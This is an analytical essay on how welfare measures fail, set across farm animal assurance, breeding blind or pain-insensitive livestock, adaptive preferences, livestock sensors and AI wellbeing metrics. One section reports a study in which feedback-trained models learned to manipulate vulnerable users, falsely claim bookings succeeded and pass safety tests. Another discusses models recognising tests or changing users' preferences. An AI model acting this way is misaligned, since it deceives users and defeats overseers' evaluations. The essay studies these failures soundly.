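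For *The performance of farm animal assessment*, Roe, Buller and Bull (2011) accompanied assessors from private assurance schemes on five farm visits. They describe two in detail, and each began with 45 minutes of paperwork. At a dairy farm, the farmers had lined up their folders in the kitchen. Their only failure at that stage was not having printed the government's codes of practice. At a pig farm, the pigs were biting each other's tails, but the farm passed because it produced a plan for dealing with the problem within 60 days.

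Tail biting can have many causes, so accepting a plan was not unreasonable, but the certificate doesn't show whether the biting stopped. Assessors also consider the condition of the animals. The same man had withdrawn certification on the spot from another farm, where the dairy cows were in inexplicably poor condition.

### Companies and governments that report on themselves

An AI company that publishes figures on its users' wellbeing is in much the same position as the farmer, because it holds the logs, chooses whom to survey and decides what counts as a bad outcome. It could exclude its heaviest users from the survey as unrepresentative, as a farmer keeps back the worst cows' milk. It could refuse difficult conversations and leave them out of its results, like the shelter that turns animals away. It could also publish a wellbeing policy that its engineers don't read.

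These are possibilities, not findings about any company. The farm cases suggest that the figures could be wrong even if nobody lies. For instance, an analyst might exclude incomplete records for sound statistical reasons, and so leave out the users who quit in distress.

The economist Bruno Frey has argued that governments judged on happiness surveys would have reason to manipulate them. A ministry could raise its score without falsifying any answers by holding the survey in summer, asking about happiness before asking about debt, or no longer interviewing people in hospitals and prisons. If low scores brought a region more money, its residents would also have a reason to report being miserable.

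This argument about incentives is not evidence that any statistics office has done such things. But happiness surveys, like animal welfare indicators, may become less reliable once rewards or penalties depend on them. The same may be true of a wellbeing score that determines an AI company's fines or its managers' bonuses.

### Models trained on users' approval

A chatbot is also scored when its developer trains it on users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a model learns if some users reward bad answers. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used language models to play the users and supply the feedback. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and training then made the kinds of reply that got a thumbs-up more likely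 and those that got a thumbs-down less likely.

There were four kinds of conversation, and the model learned to misbehave in all of them:

- In therapy-like chats, users wanted to do something harmful and approved of replies that supported them. The model learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence.
- When users asked for help with a booking, the booking tool failed, but they couldn't see the error. They tended to give bad ratings if the model mentioned it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk people out of it, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.
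- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, the model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- When users asked about politics, it learned to agree strongly even with extreme views.

The original model had behaved properly except in some of its advice to undecided users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

Williams and colleagues recognised that many real people in a therapy-like chat would prefer an honest answer, so they made only some of the simulated users susceptible. They put hints in these users' background information that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them and encourage their harmful plans, while behaving properly with everyone else.

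A small minority like this is easy to miss. If 2% of conversations involve a susceptible user, an auditor who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none of them. Average satisfaction wouldn't reveal the manipulation either, because the manipulated users are satisfied. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the manipulative models often scored no worse than the original, and sometimes better.

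Adding safety examples during training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead.

These experiments show that training on ratings *can* produce targeted manipulation, but they don't measure how often it does. Williams and colleagues used a model that was small even for 2024 and designed the feedback to be exploitable. They call the setup with undecided users unrealistic. The hints about who was gullible may also have been more obvious than those in real conversations, though a chatbot that remembers months of someone's messages could have many.

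Later evidence comes from real users but is less direct. OpenAI had added users' ratings to the training of its sycophantic GPT-4o update. Anthropic found that users gave high ratings to potentially disempowering conversations, which is the kind of feedback that Williams and colleagues had to simulate. Neither case was a test of whether a model had learned to single out susceptible people.

### Whether the model is a tool or an agent

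Whether this failure is adversarial depends on whether one describes the model as a tool or an agent, though the replies and the harm are the same either way. If the model is a tool, only the developer has aims. The developer tried to raise approval, and training produced replies that raise it without benefiting the user, so the failure is causal, like giving cows a painkiller before an inspection. If the model is an agent that seeks approval, the failure is adversarial, because the model is exploiting the measure its developer uses to judge it, like the farmer who hides lame cows in a shed.

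The second description isn't needed to explain the experiments. Training strengthened whichever randomly sampled replies scored well, so the model didn't need a plan. Williams and colleagues also gave the trained models a hidden scratchpad to reason in. Some of what the models wrote there was consistent with strategic manipulation but, most noticeably, their reasoning had become distorted to justify whatever training had rewarded.

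Whether the model is better described as a tool or an agent does matter for choosing checks. Training adapts a model to the measures used in training. If the model is a tool, a developer can ask users a month later whether they regret its advice, and can learn from the answers if they are kept out of training. This works as long as nobody uses the answers to choose between models, since that would make them a target too. An agent might work out what a hidden test measures, or recognise a test and behave well in it, even if training never rewarded it for doing so. The developer would then also need tests that look like ordinary use.

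Evaluators need to be careful even if the model is only a tool. The models in the experiments behaved differently with different users, so an evaluator who always posed as a confident, independent person would have missed the harm. It therefore makes sense to design tests as if the model might be an agent. If it isn't, the developer has wasted some effort. This precaution shouldn't shift the blame to the model, because the developer still chose to reward approval.

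### What farm assurance suggests about remedies

Private assurance schemes do most of the farm inspection in the UK. *Taking responsibility* (Bhattacharya and Asthana Gibson, 2024), a think-tank report sponsored by the campaign group Animal Equality, says that public bodies inspect about 3% of farms a year for health and welfare. Assurance schemes typically visit their members every 12 to 18 months. Their record offers some evidence on three remedies: independent assessors, unannounced visits and hidden measures.

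Assurance assessors are only partly independent, because farmers' fees pay for the inspections. Bhattacharya and Asthana Gibson argue that this encourages schemes to overlook breaches. Expelling a farm can cut it off from supermarkets, which makes the threat powerful but may make assessors reluctant to carry it out. When official inspectors visited farms between 2003 and 2008, they found breaches on 19% of those in schemes and 31% of those outside. The schemes may have improved their members, or better farms may have been more likely to join. The inspectors didn't choose these farms at random, so neither figure applies to farms in general.

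This comparison doesn't show what would happen if someone else paid the assessors. Still, if a company can replace its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient. An AI regulator could avoid this by assigning the auditor and charging the company a fixed fee. The regulator should also have penalties milder than taking a product off the market, since an auditor might hesitate to report a fault that would shut the company down.

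**Unannounced visits** would make it harder to fill in a medicine book the day before, but would do much less about an unused health plan or milk that a farmer discards all year. Bhattacharya and Asthana Gibson cite undercover footage from more than 40 farms in the RSPCA's assurance scheme, including footage of dead pigs left in sheds for days and chicks dying. Campaigners choose what to publish, so the footage shows that assessments can miss serious problems but not how often. An assessor for the same scheme told Roe and colleagues in 2008 that farmers could expect spot checks, so occasional surprise visits may not be enough.

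A related approach is to use data that the farmer doesn't collect. Officials at British slaughterhouses record deaths and diseases among chickens, and unusually bad results trigger a report to the farm and to government inspectors. Farms that receive these reports improve modestly, according to Bhattacharya and Asthana Gibson. Some of that improvement may be regression to the mean, because a farm that has just had an exceptionally bad result will usually do better next time anyway. The system also depends on where the government sets the threshold for a report, and Defra raised it, so fewer farms trigger one.

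Farm assurance provides little evidence on **hiding the measure**, since farmers need to know a standard to meet it. Assessors also use some unwritten signs. One told Roe and colleagues that a clean, tidy yard indicated what he would find in the paperwork and among the animals, but a farmer who learns this can tidy the yard without improving anything else. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, says secrecy works best if people understand the goal but not the exact measure, and that it becomes less effective as they work out the measure. It can also seem unfair. He suggests changing a secret measure after each use, as teachers do with exam questions.

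To follow this advice, an AI regulator could announce that it will test whether chatbots exploit dependent users, but keep the test conversations secret. Afterwards, it could publish them so that companies can challenge the results, and it could write new ones for the next round. The new conversations should differ in kind, because Manheim warns that adding measures doesn't help if people can exploit them all in the same way.

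Random access to records may be the remedy that carries over most easily. Bhattacharya and Asthana Gibson want large farms to install cameras, as slaughterhouses must, and to hand over footage when inspectors ask for it at random. Chatbot companies already have conversation logs, so a regulator could choose a past date without warning and draw its own sample of that day's conversations, with extra ones from users who seem dependent on the chatbot. But strangers would then read private conversations, many of them from the people the check is meant to protect. Automated analysis could reduce this intrusion, but the company would be grading itself again if its own model did the analysis.

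## Changing the animal or the person to fit the measure

A farmer can improve a flock's welfare measurements by buying hens that mind crowding less. An inspector with honest records and free access to every barn may then find few wounds, low stress hormones and hardly any deaths, even though the cages are as crowded as ever.

Broiler breeders selected for yield and harmed the birds as a side effect. In the cases below, people alter the animal to improve its welfare, or at least its measured welfare, without changing its conditions. If the altered animals do feel better, it is hard to say the measure has failed, yet many people find the idea repellent.

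### Hens that cannot see

A mutation called *rc* leaves some Rhode Island Red chickens blind from hatching. Ali (1983), in *The effect of ’rc’ mutation on the performance of chickens*, compared blind and sighted hens for two months at two densities and two flock sizes. The blind hens laid 12.7% more eggs and took 44.1 grams less feed a day from the trough, with no significant difference in weight gain. They also kept more of their feathers, and density and flock size affected their performance less. Ali and Cheng published the egg and feed results in 1985.

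The blind hens used feed more efficiently, though some of the difference may come from feed that the sighted hens spilled. The evidence on welfare is weaker. Ali also measured stress hormones, adrenal glands and white blood cells, but claimed only "circumstantial evidence" that the blind hens were under less stress. That caution was right, because the blind hens were also less active socially, and activity can raise stress hormones in a contented bird.

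The experiment also did not test severe crowding. Its tighter pens gave each hen 1,000 square centimetres. A typical American battery cage gives each hen 412 to 438 square centimetres, according to *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* (2014).

*The Effect of Lack of Visual Input on the Development of Fear* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports a test of fear in the same line of chickens. The experimenter laid each bird on its back, held it for 15 seconds and let go. Frightened chickens tend to lie still, so researchers treat a longer time before getting up as a sign of more fear. The blind birds took more attempts to immobilize and generally got up sooner, which suggests they were less afraid.

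But the mutation also disrupts a chemical messenger that brain cells use, and it may suppress the freezing response directly. If so, a blind bird could be terrified and still get up, much as paralysed cattle can suffer without bellowing. Also, at ten weeks of age, blind males still got up sooner than sighted birds, but blind females, the sex that egg farms keep, no longer did.

Other evidence is less favourable to blindness. *Behavioural consequences of visual deprivation occurring at hatch* attributes abnormal behaviours in blind chickens to the complete loss of vision, whether or not the birds could see at first. Collins, Forkman and colleagues (2011) note in *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry* that sight guides most of what poultry do and matters to their welfare.

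Blind hens may not be suited to existing barns. The Poultry Site's *Researcher Delves Into Why Naturally Blind Chickens Perform Better* (2007) describes a strain in which some chicks lose their sight within three weeks of hatching. Their keepers had to replace the nipple drinkers with cups, which the birds could find more easily, and the blind birds adapted better when they had sighted birds to follow.

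### Hens that survive in shared cages

The geneticist William Muir changed hens in a different way. Egg producers usually keep several hens to a cage, but breeders had selected hens partly on how well they laid when housed alone, which doesn't show what a hen would do to her cagemates.

Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, kept each family of White Leghorns together in a cage and selected or rejected the whole family. A hen that pecked her relatives to death therefore made her own family less likely to be selected. Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality fell from 68% to 8.8%, about the same as among unselected hens that lived alone (9.1%). Eggs per hen originally placed in the cages rose from 91 to 237.

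*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, written partly by the team that bred these hens, describes a later comparison with a commercial line that had gone through roughly twenty more years of selection for production in single cages. The commercial line laid the most eggs when each hen lived alone. In cages of twelve, 89% of its hens died by 58 weeks of age, compared with 20% of Muir's hens and 54% of an unselected line. The comparison did not use beak trimming or dim lighting, which commercial farms use to limit pecking.

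Muir concluded that his selection had improved the hens' well-being, and it surely had for those that would otherwise have died of pecking. But survival doesn't show whether a hen is content. The 2014 review cites an experiment in which a flighty strain panicked when disturbed, but its heartbeat returned to normal sooner than that of a more docile strain. The docile birds may have been too frightened to move. Muir's hens also still lived in cages that prevent dust-bathing and nesting.

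### Livestock that mind pain less

*Knocking Out Pain in Livestock* (Shriver, 2009) proposes a more direct change. Pain has a sensory side (where it is, how strong it is, whether it burns or stabs) and an affective side (how much one minds it). Different parts of the brain support the two. Some patients with damage to the anterior cingulate, a region towards the front of the brain, report still feeling pain but no longer finding it unpleasant. Morphine has a similar effect.

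Rats seem to have the same division. If a stimulus hurts a rat's sore paw whenever the rat is in a dark chamber, the rat comes to prefer a light one. After damage to the anterior cingulate or a dose of morphine, it still pulls its paw away but no longer comes to prefer the light chamber.

Shriver describes two genetic changes in mice that might reduce the affective side of pain. Mice without the enzymes AC1 and AC8 reacted normally to heat, but licked their paws much less than other mice in the hours after an irritating injection. Mice without the peptide P311 also reacted normally to heat and pressure, but did not learn to avoid the place where they had received such an injection.

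Shriver argues that factory farming causes a great deal of unnecessary suffering, and that too few people will give up meat to end it. People might accept meat from engineered animals, though, if it cost them little and caused less suffering, so farms should replace their livestock with animals that lack the affective side of pain. He says several of these claims could prove false, and treats the argument as a reason to investigate them.

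He also considers the risk that an animal that minds pain less might injure itself more often, because it would be slower to learn what to avoid, and that farm workers might handle it more carelessly. Fear and anxiety might also remain if the change affected only pain. He would prefer meat grown from cells, because it removes any uncertainty about whether an animal is suffering.

The point about learning also weakens the evidence from mice. A mouse that suffers but cannot remember where it suffered would pass the place test, as would one that doesn't mind the pain. Researchers could check this by testing whether the altered mice can still learn to return to a place where they found food. Until they rule out memory failure, the missing aversion may be an ordinary proxy failure, in which the mice still suffer but the test doesn't detect it.

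### The argument premise by premise

*Disenhancement* means changing animals in ways that reduce their capacities. In 2008 the philosopher Paul Thompson called the case of blind chickens a philosophical conundrum. *Making Better Sense of Animal Disenhancement* explains that the arguments seem to favour creating blind chickens because they would suffer less, but most people intuitively think it would be wrong.

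The case for blind hens needs four premises:

1. A hen's welfare consists only of how her life feels to her.
2. In a crowded cage, a blind hen feels better than a sighted hen would.
3. The cages will stay equally crowded whichever hens live in them.
4. Nothing apart from welfare counts against breeding blind hens.

It follows that a farmer with crowded cages should fill them with blind hens. If all four premises are true, a low wound count in such a flock is good news, and no Goodhart effect has occurred.

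Experiments can test only the second premise, and the evidence for it is thin. *The Blind Hens' Challenge* (Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues, 2014) argues that even people who think only welfare matters have empirical and theoretical reasons for concern about breeding blind hens. But better evidence could emerge, or a breeder could produce a more comfortable bird. If the blind hen does feel better, anyone who still objects has to reject one of the other premises.

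### Whether welfare is more than feeling

One can reject the first premise by arguing that a good life for a hen includes seeing, exploring or dust-bathing, not just feeling content. This argument is easy to confuse with a complaint about measurement, but the 2014 review's discussion of dust-bathing helps tell them apart.

Breeders might produce a hen that never dust-bathes. If she still wants to, the missing behaviour hides her frustration and the indicator has failed. If the breeders also remove the desire, she may itch, because dust-bathing controls parasites, and the indicator fails to detect that too. If she has no parasites either, she doesn't want to dust-bathe and feels no worse for not doing it. Anyone who still thinks she has lost something disagrees with the breeders about what welfare is.

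The same test applies to sight. A blind hen may miss the pleasures of exploring, and someone who cares only about feelings should count that as a loss. If the blind hen has as much pleasure as a sighted one, the remaining objection is that seeing itself is part of a good life for a hen.

Anyone who holds that view has to weigh sight against pain, since few people would prefer a sighted hen pecked raw to a comfortable blind one. They also have to explain which capacities matter, since Muir's hens seem to have lost some of their inclination to peck their cage mates, and hardly anyone would call that a loss for the hens.

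The opposite view, that welfare is felt experience, also has a difficult case. United Poultry Concerns' *Should We Genetically “Disenhance” Animals on Factory Farms to Improve Their “Welfare”?* describes an engineer's prediction from the 1990s that egg and chicken production would come to resemble industrial heart-lung machines. A bird that felt nothing would get a perfect score on a measure that counts only suffering. Someone who also counts pleasure can reply that such a bird has no welfare at all, good or bad. So people who agree that welfare is felt experience can still disagree about the goal.

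### Whether the change wrongs the hen

A critic might instead accept that the blind hen is better off and reject the fourth premise. The philosopher Tom Regan, for example, held that sentient animals have a right to respectful treatment, which people violate by treating them as mere things. Shriver replies that if factory farming will continue anyway, people can either violate animals' rights and make them suffer, or only violate their rights.

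It is also hard to identify a hen that the breeder has wronged. A farmer who fits a sighted hen with a device that restricts her vision may make that hen worse off, but a breeder who raises a blind line brings different hens into existence. If one of them has a life worth living, it is hard to say that the breeder made her worse off, because she would not otherwise have existed. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. The argument is weaker if life in the cage is so bad that it isn't worth living.

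The wrong may lie in the character of the people who do the breeding. *Valerie Racine's Commentary on "Animal Disenhancement & Human Enhancement"* quotes Thompson's suggestion that the project shows "the vices of pride, or arrogance, of coldness, and of calculating venality". *Animal Disenhancement in Moral Context* compares disenhancing animals with disenhancing humans and argues that animal disenhancement doesn't address the underlying oppression.

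These objections explain the discomfort better than any claim about the hen's feelings, but they are weaker if the breeder acts from pity. It would be strange to accuse someone of coldness if they produced blind hens reluctantly, after failing to get the cages banned. They might still be treating the hen as a part to fit a machine, but much ordinary breeding, including Muir's, does the same.

A blog post from Oxford's Uehiro Centre mentions a survey in which vegetarians and members of the animal protection community strongly opposed creating pain-free laboratory animals. Their opposition suggests that reducing suffering was not their only goal, though it doesn't show that the idea is wrong.

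### Whether the cages would stay the same

The third premise holds only if changing the hens has no effect on their housing. Suppose a farmer adds hens to each cage until one in ten dies every year. Ordinary hens reach that point at five to a cage, and calmer hens at nine. If the farmer switches to calmer hens and keeps nine to a cage, one in ten still dies every year, but each hen has little more than half the space.

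The 2014 review says that group selection might let farmers keep hens more densely or in larger groups, but warns that the hens' greater ability to cope should not justify extreme conditions. Farmers' stocking records could show whether they keep group-selected hens this way.

Housing can also improve without changing the hens. The European Union banned battery cages from 2012, after campaigns on behalf of sighted birds. If the hens had seemed comfortable, the campaigners would have had a weaker case. Shriver's claim that too few people will give up meat raises a similar doubt, since better housing laws can also reduce suffering.

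Even someone who cares only about hens' feelings can accept this reply and oppose blind hens, because they would delay a change that would make hens happier still. But the reply is much less persuasive against Muir's selection. Pecking and cannibalism are serious problems in cage-free barns too, so calmer hens could make better housing safer. Preliminary observations suggest that Muir's hens also got on better in large floor pens. But when breeders crossed them with a commercial line, the offspring's aggression and mortality were more like the commercial birds', which matters because many farms use crosses.

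### People who adjust to what they can have

People can change to suit poor conditions without anyone breeding them for it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. Elster calls this an *adaptive preference*. A person with such a preference stops wanting something because it is out of reach, without noticing that this is the reason. Elster distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less.

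The economist Amartya Sen saw a problem with judging people's lives by how satisfied they say they are, because people can get used to deprivation. He cited a health survey from near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which widowers complained of poor health far more often than widows. Sen thought the widows were more deprived but had become used to it.

If the survey was meant to find out who was ill, the widows' answers were a bad proxy, and a doctor could have shown this by examining them. The answers may have been accurate if it was meant to find out who was content, in which case the disagreement is over whether contentment was the right thing to ask about.

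In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water. They showed little anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. Then they began to demand better services. An official whose bonus depended on their satisfaction would have had reason to cancel the programme. Dawkins's battery hens are a loose parallel, since they came to prefer the outdoor run only once they were used to it.

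Not every adjustment is suspect. Someone who can no longer walk may find new pleasures and say truthfully that life is good, and it would be insulting to dismiss that as a symptom of deprivation. A critic who distrusts people's contentment needs another standard for how well they live, and has to explain why it should override people's own judgment of their lives.

### Making satisfaction cheaper

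A simple model shows why an AI system might end up changing people's expectations. Suppose satisfaction is the quality of what someone gets minus the quality they expect. A tutoring chatbot gives help of quality 6 to a student who expects 8, so her satisfaction is −2. If the developer improves the help to 7, her satisfaction rises to −1. If the chatbot instead persuades her that 5 is normal, her satisfaction rises to +1, even though the quality of the help is still 6.

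The system could also make her tastes easier to serve. A music app can satisfy a listener more reliably if he comes to like songs that resemble the last one. A companion app has less competition if its users come to find other people tiresome.

These are possibilities, not findings about any product, but experiments have produced something similar. The model that Williams and colleagues trained sometimes talked simulated users out of trips it couldn't book. Sycophantic answers also made people less willing to make up after a conflict, which would make it easier to satisfy them with advice not to apologise.

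### When the system changes the preferences that judge it

The usual mathematical model of a system that learns from rewards assumes a fixed reward function, R(s, a), which gives the value of taking action *a* in situation *s*. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces this with R_θ(s, a), where θ stands for what the person currently wants. Because the system's actions can change θ, someone has to decide which θ to use to evaluate the result.

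A hypothetical video service can recommend either serious films or light clips. The viewer's tastes stay the same if it recommends films, but if it recommends clips, she watches them without much pleasure for two weeks and then her tastes change. The table gives the value of a week of films and of a week of clips.

| Recommendation | By her original tastes | By her later tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Serious films | 8 | 2 |
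| Light clips | 3 | 9 |

The service should recommend films if it goes by the viewer's original tastes, and clips if it goes by her later ones. She would give both sets of scores sincerely, and neither contains an error.

A developer might try to avoid the choice by adding up what she feels each week. Over *n* weeks, films give a total of 8n. Clips give 3 in each of the first two weeks and 9 in each week after that, for a total of 9n − 12. The totals are equal at 12 weeks, so to maximize the total, a service that plans for a shorter period should recommend films, and one that plans for a longer period should change her tastes. A longer planning period therefore favors manipulation, even though it sounds more responsible.

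Planning only for the current week would prevent it, but would also rule out some good influences. If the labels were swapped, the viewer would begin by preferring clips and learn to love serious films after two dull weeks. The scores would be the same in both cases, but many people would call the second change education.

A more cautious rule is to influence someone only if both their original and later preferences favour the result. In the example, this rule forbids both the switch to clips and the education. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of defining the system's objective and found that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious.

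*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI systems should instead meet standards that suit their social role and that the people affected would agree on. A tutor might then be allowed to change a student's tastes, while a shopping assistant might not. This seems more promising than searching for the right way to add up scores, but people would still have to agree on the standards.

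A developer can reduce the number of hard cases by asking users beforehand which changes they would welcome. A user who asks for help learning to enjoy running, for example, has approved of the influence in advance. The developer can also explain afterwards how the change came about and ask whether the user still approves. There is little to dispute if the two answers agree, but if they differ, the developer can't determine which one should count by running another survey.

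### What a perfect measure would leave open

A meter that measured an animal's feelings exactly would detect fear in a blind bird that doesn't freeze and suffering in a mouse that can't remember where it was hurt. It would therefore show whether the second premise of the argument for blind hens is true, but not whether sight is part of a hen's welfare or whether breeding her to fit the cage is wrong.

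When people agree on the goal and only the proxy has failed, as with the paralysed cattle, a better measure helps. When they disagree about the goal, the measure may be accurate, but they still dispute whether it measures the right thing. The viewer's two sets of scores reflect this kind of disagreement, and more precise versions of both would still rank the recommendations in opposite orders.

Sandøe, Forkman and Jensen (2012), in *The interaction of ethical questions and farm animal welfare science*, say it is now widely recognised that scientists cannot assess animal welfare without making ethical assumptions. A regulator that adopts a wellbeing score for chatbots will also make ethical assumptions and should state them, such as whether a user's present satisfaction counts if the chatbot has changed what the user wants.

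Another reason to keep some resource-based indicators is that the subject can be altered. An animal-based score can improve because the cage got better or because the hen changed, and you can't tell which from the score alone. A resource-based indicator such as cage size doesn't depend on the hen. Similarly, an auditor of a tutoring chatbot could test its teaching quality separately from students' satisfaction, and would then notice if satisfaction rose while the teaching stayed the same.

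## AI systems that score and manage farm animals

The animal and AI cases overlap on some farms, where software scores the animals and sometimes acts on the score without waiting for a person. This is part of *precision livestock farming*, which *A Systematic Review of Precision Livestock Farming in the Poultry Sector* defines as technology that automatically monitors animals and their surroundings in real time and either informs the farmer or activates automated controls.

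The process starts with a sensor, such as a camera over a walkway, a microphone in a pig barn or a motion sensor on a cow's collar. A model uses the recording to estimate, for instance, whether a cow is lame or how much the pigs are coughing. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the software alerts the farmer or operates equipment such as fans. *A Framework for Transparency in Precision Livestock Farming* explains that in a *closed loop*, the system corrects itself from its own data without human guidance.

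### From a cow's walk to a lameness score

CattleEye sells a system for detecting lame cows. An ordinary surveillance camera films them from above as they leave the milking parlour, and the footage goes to the company's servers. The software outlines each cow, identifies her by her coat pattern and head shape, and tracks points on her body for at least two seconds. A neural network converts the movement of those points into a score from 0 (walks well) to 100 (walks very badly). A cow that scores 50 or more counts as lame, and the farmer can then examine her feet.

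*Initial validation of an intelligent video surveillance system for automatic detection* (Anagnostopoulos, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) tested the system on three British farms. A vet scored the herds about once a week without seeing the system's results. Across 6,040 pairs of scores, the vet and the system agreed 86.9% of the time on whether a cow was lame.

The raw agreement rate is weak evidence of accuracy because only 12% of the vet's scores were for lameness. A system that rated every cow as sound would have agreed with the vet 87.9% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement. But two vets who scored some of the same cows reached only 0.41 with each other. Anagnostopoulos and colleagues also note that kappa can be misleadingly low when few animals are lame.

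The cows' feet provide a better test. The vet examined 84 cows at hoof trimming, and the published rates imply that 21 of them had potentially painful lesions. The system had flagged 11 of the 21, while the vet had flagged 6. It had also flagged 12 of the other 63 cows, compared with the vet's 7. The system missed nearly half of the cows with these lesions but found more of them than the vet, a lameness specialist who had only a few seconds to watch each cow. With so few cows, some of that difference may be due to chance.

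*Video-Based Automated Lameness Detection for Dairy Cows* (2025) reports a later evaluation with 7,709 cows on 11 UK farms, which also found strong agreement with vets. It notes that the two evaluations share some authors and that the company has not disclosed how its neural network works.

### How many products have passed an outside test

Stygar, Gómez and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review on Commercially Available and Validated Sensor Technologies*, found 129 products on sale that could help assess the welfare of dairy cattle. Only 18 (14%) had an external validation, meaning a published test on herds other than those used to develop the product. The share was 30% for motion sensors but 10% or less for cameras, load cells, milk sensors and boluses, which are sensors that sit in a cow's stomach.

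External validation isn't always independent. A third of the 42 validation papers had an author who had helped develop the technology or represented the company behind it. The products that did best mostly measured lying, standing and chewing the cud, and those that scored body condition or detected mastitis did worse. Stygar and colleagues conclude that the available sensors have little potential to assess appropriate behaviour, one of the four Welfare Quality principles. A composite score that used only these sensors would therefore leave out much of what a cow does for its own sake.

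*A Systematic Review on Validated Precision Livestock Farming Technologies for Pig Production* (Gómez, Stygar and colleagues, 2021) found 83 precision livestock farming products for pigs on sale. *Twelve Threats of Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) for Animal Welfare* (Tuyttens, Molento and Benaissa, 2022) cites a finding that only 23% of publications on such technology for pigs included proper validation.

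Newer reviews mostly count studies instead of products, but they find similar weaknesses. *Hooves, Sensors, and Signals* (Hudson, Nicodemus and colleagues, 2026) reviews 43 studies of automated lameness detection and warns that tests within a single farm tend to inflate accuracy. One system was 99.55% accurate in a study of six cows, while another that used routine data from ten farms was 75% accurate. *Precision Livestock Farming and Biomedical Engineering* (2026) finds that performance typically drops by 10 to 15% on real farms or independent data. *Integrating physiological indicators and Precision Livestock Farming to support European animal welfare* (Pastorelli, Iacono and colleagues, 2026) reviews 144 studies and finds none that used precision livestock farming to examine antimicrobial use or the relationship between people and animals.

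### What continuous measurement can catch

Even a mediocre sensor has a large advantage over an inspector who comes once a year. If a cow is lame for six weeks, an annual visit has about a 12% chance of happening during that time. A camera at the parlour exit can score her 14 to 21 times a week, so one slip or a crowded passage hardly affects her weekly average. The software can also compare her walk with how she usually walks.

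Sensors may detect changes before people can. Hudson and colleagues describe a study of 38 cases of lameness in which 21 cows had become less active 7 to 10 days before they showed clinical signs. But the study's screening threshold was a 5% drop from the cow's recent average, and healthy cows probably cross that threshold fairly often.

Frequent checks also produce frequent false alarms. Suppose that 25 cows in a herd of 200 have painful feet. At the rates from the hoof-trimming test, CattleEye's system would flag 13 of them along with 33 other cows. A farmer who examined every flagged cow would find nothing seriously wrong with most of them, and might stop checking the cows it flags.

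Many farmers seem to ignore alerts. Tuyttens and colleagues cite a study in which only 21% of alerts about reduced activity, eating or lying led dairy farmers to check the cow. Farmers were more likely to check if they got fewer than 20 alerts a day and if the alert came on a weekday. A more sensitive system could therefore help fewer cows if it sent too many alerts.

### Observed failures and predicted ones

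Tuyttens and colleagues list twelve threats to animals from precision livestock farming and say the evidence for them varies considerably. The table summarizes that evidence.

| Threat | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Technical breakdowns | Observed: a risk factor for neglect on Danish pig and cattle farms |
| Harm from the equipment | Observed: a wearable tracker injured chickens, and its replacement attracted mites |
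| Poor validation | Observed: most products lack an external test |
| Measuring what is easy instead of what matters | Observed in what farmers buy; effect on animals uncertain |
| Too much or too little trust | Observed for too little trust; little evidence of too much |
| Less time with animals | Predicted |
| Loss of skill in caring for animals | Predicted |
| Housing designed to suit the sensors | Predicted |
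| More intensive farming | Larger farms use more of the technology, but this doesn't show that it made them grow |
| Wider gaps in concern between species | Speculative |
| Animals treated more as instruments | Speculative |
| Cheaper animal products and higher consumption | Speculative |

Cough monitors have also failed in trials. SoundTalks, a commercial system, records sound in pig barns and sends it to the company's cloud, where an algorithm picks out coughs and gives the herd a respiratory score from 0 to 100. A score below 60 triggers a yellow warning and a score below 40 triggers a red one, according to *Minimum carbon dioxide is a key predictor of the respiratory health*.

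*Artificial Intelligence for Automatic Monitoring of Respiratory Health Conditions* describes two trials in which researchers infected pigs with a respiratory disease. In one, the monitoring device gave its first alert 27 days after the infection had reached pigs that the researchers hadn't inoculated. In the other, the device never raised an alarm, although some pigs died. According to the review, this was because the device was built for large groups of pigs.

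The score may also miss a gradual increase in coughing. According to *Monitoring of Respiratory Disease Patterns in a Multimicrobially Infected Pig Population*, it compares each day's coughing with the previous day's. If the algorithm makes no other comparison, a barn where coughing gets slightly worse every day could keep a good score for a long time. The algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it makes other comparisons.

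In these observed failures, the sensors were inaccurate or uncomfortable, or people ignored them. None is clearly a Goodhart effect, because nobody had been optimizing the scores. The pressure to optimize them begins when equipment or payments depend on them.

### When the score controls the equipment

Sows sometimes crush their piglets by lying on them. A device called SmartGuard already intervenes when it detects the squeal of a trapped piglet. Silicon Prairie News' *SwineTech seeks to save piglets from a crushing demise* (2017) describes how a strap on the sow vibrates, then shocks her if she doesn't move. In National Hog Farmer's *get me mama*, Matthew Rooda of SwineTech says that the sow stands up 87% of the time and estimates that the device protects more than a million pigs.

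Those are the company's own figures, and the 87% doesn't measure how many piglets survive. Pigs squeal for many reasons, so the company trained its software to distinguish a crushed piglet from a hungry or irritated one. If the software mistakes another squeal for a crushed piglet's, the sow may still stand up, and the false alarm will look like a success.

*Sow posture detection for determining piglet crushing through a camera system* describes a system that warns farmers when a sow changes posture unusually often. Judged hour by hour, it detected 62.5% of crushing events and correctly gave no warning in 60.25% of other periods. If it ran all day, it would give nine or ten false warnings per sow. If false alarms like these triggered an automatic strap worn by the sow, she couldn't ignore them as a farmer can.

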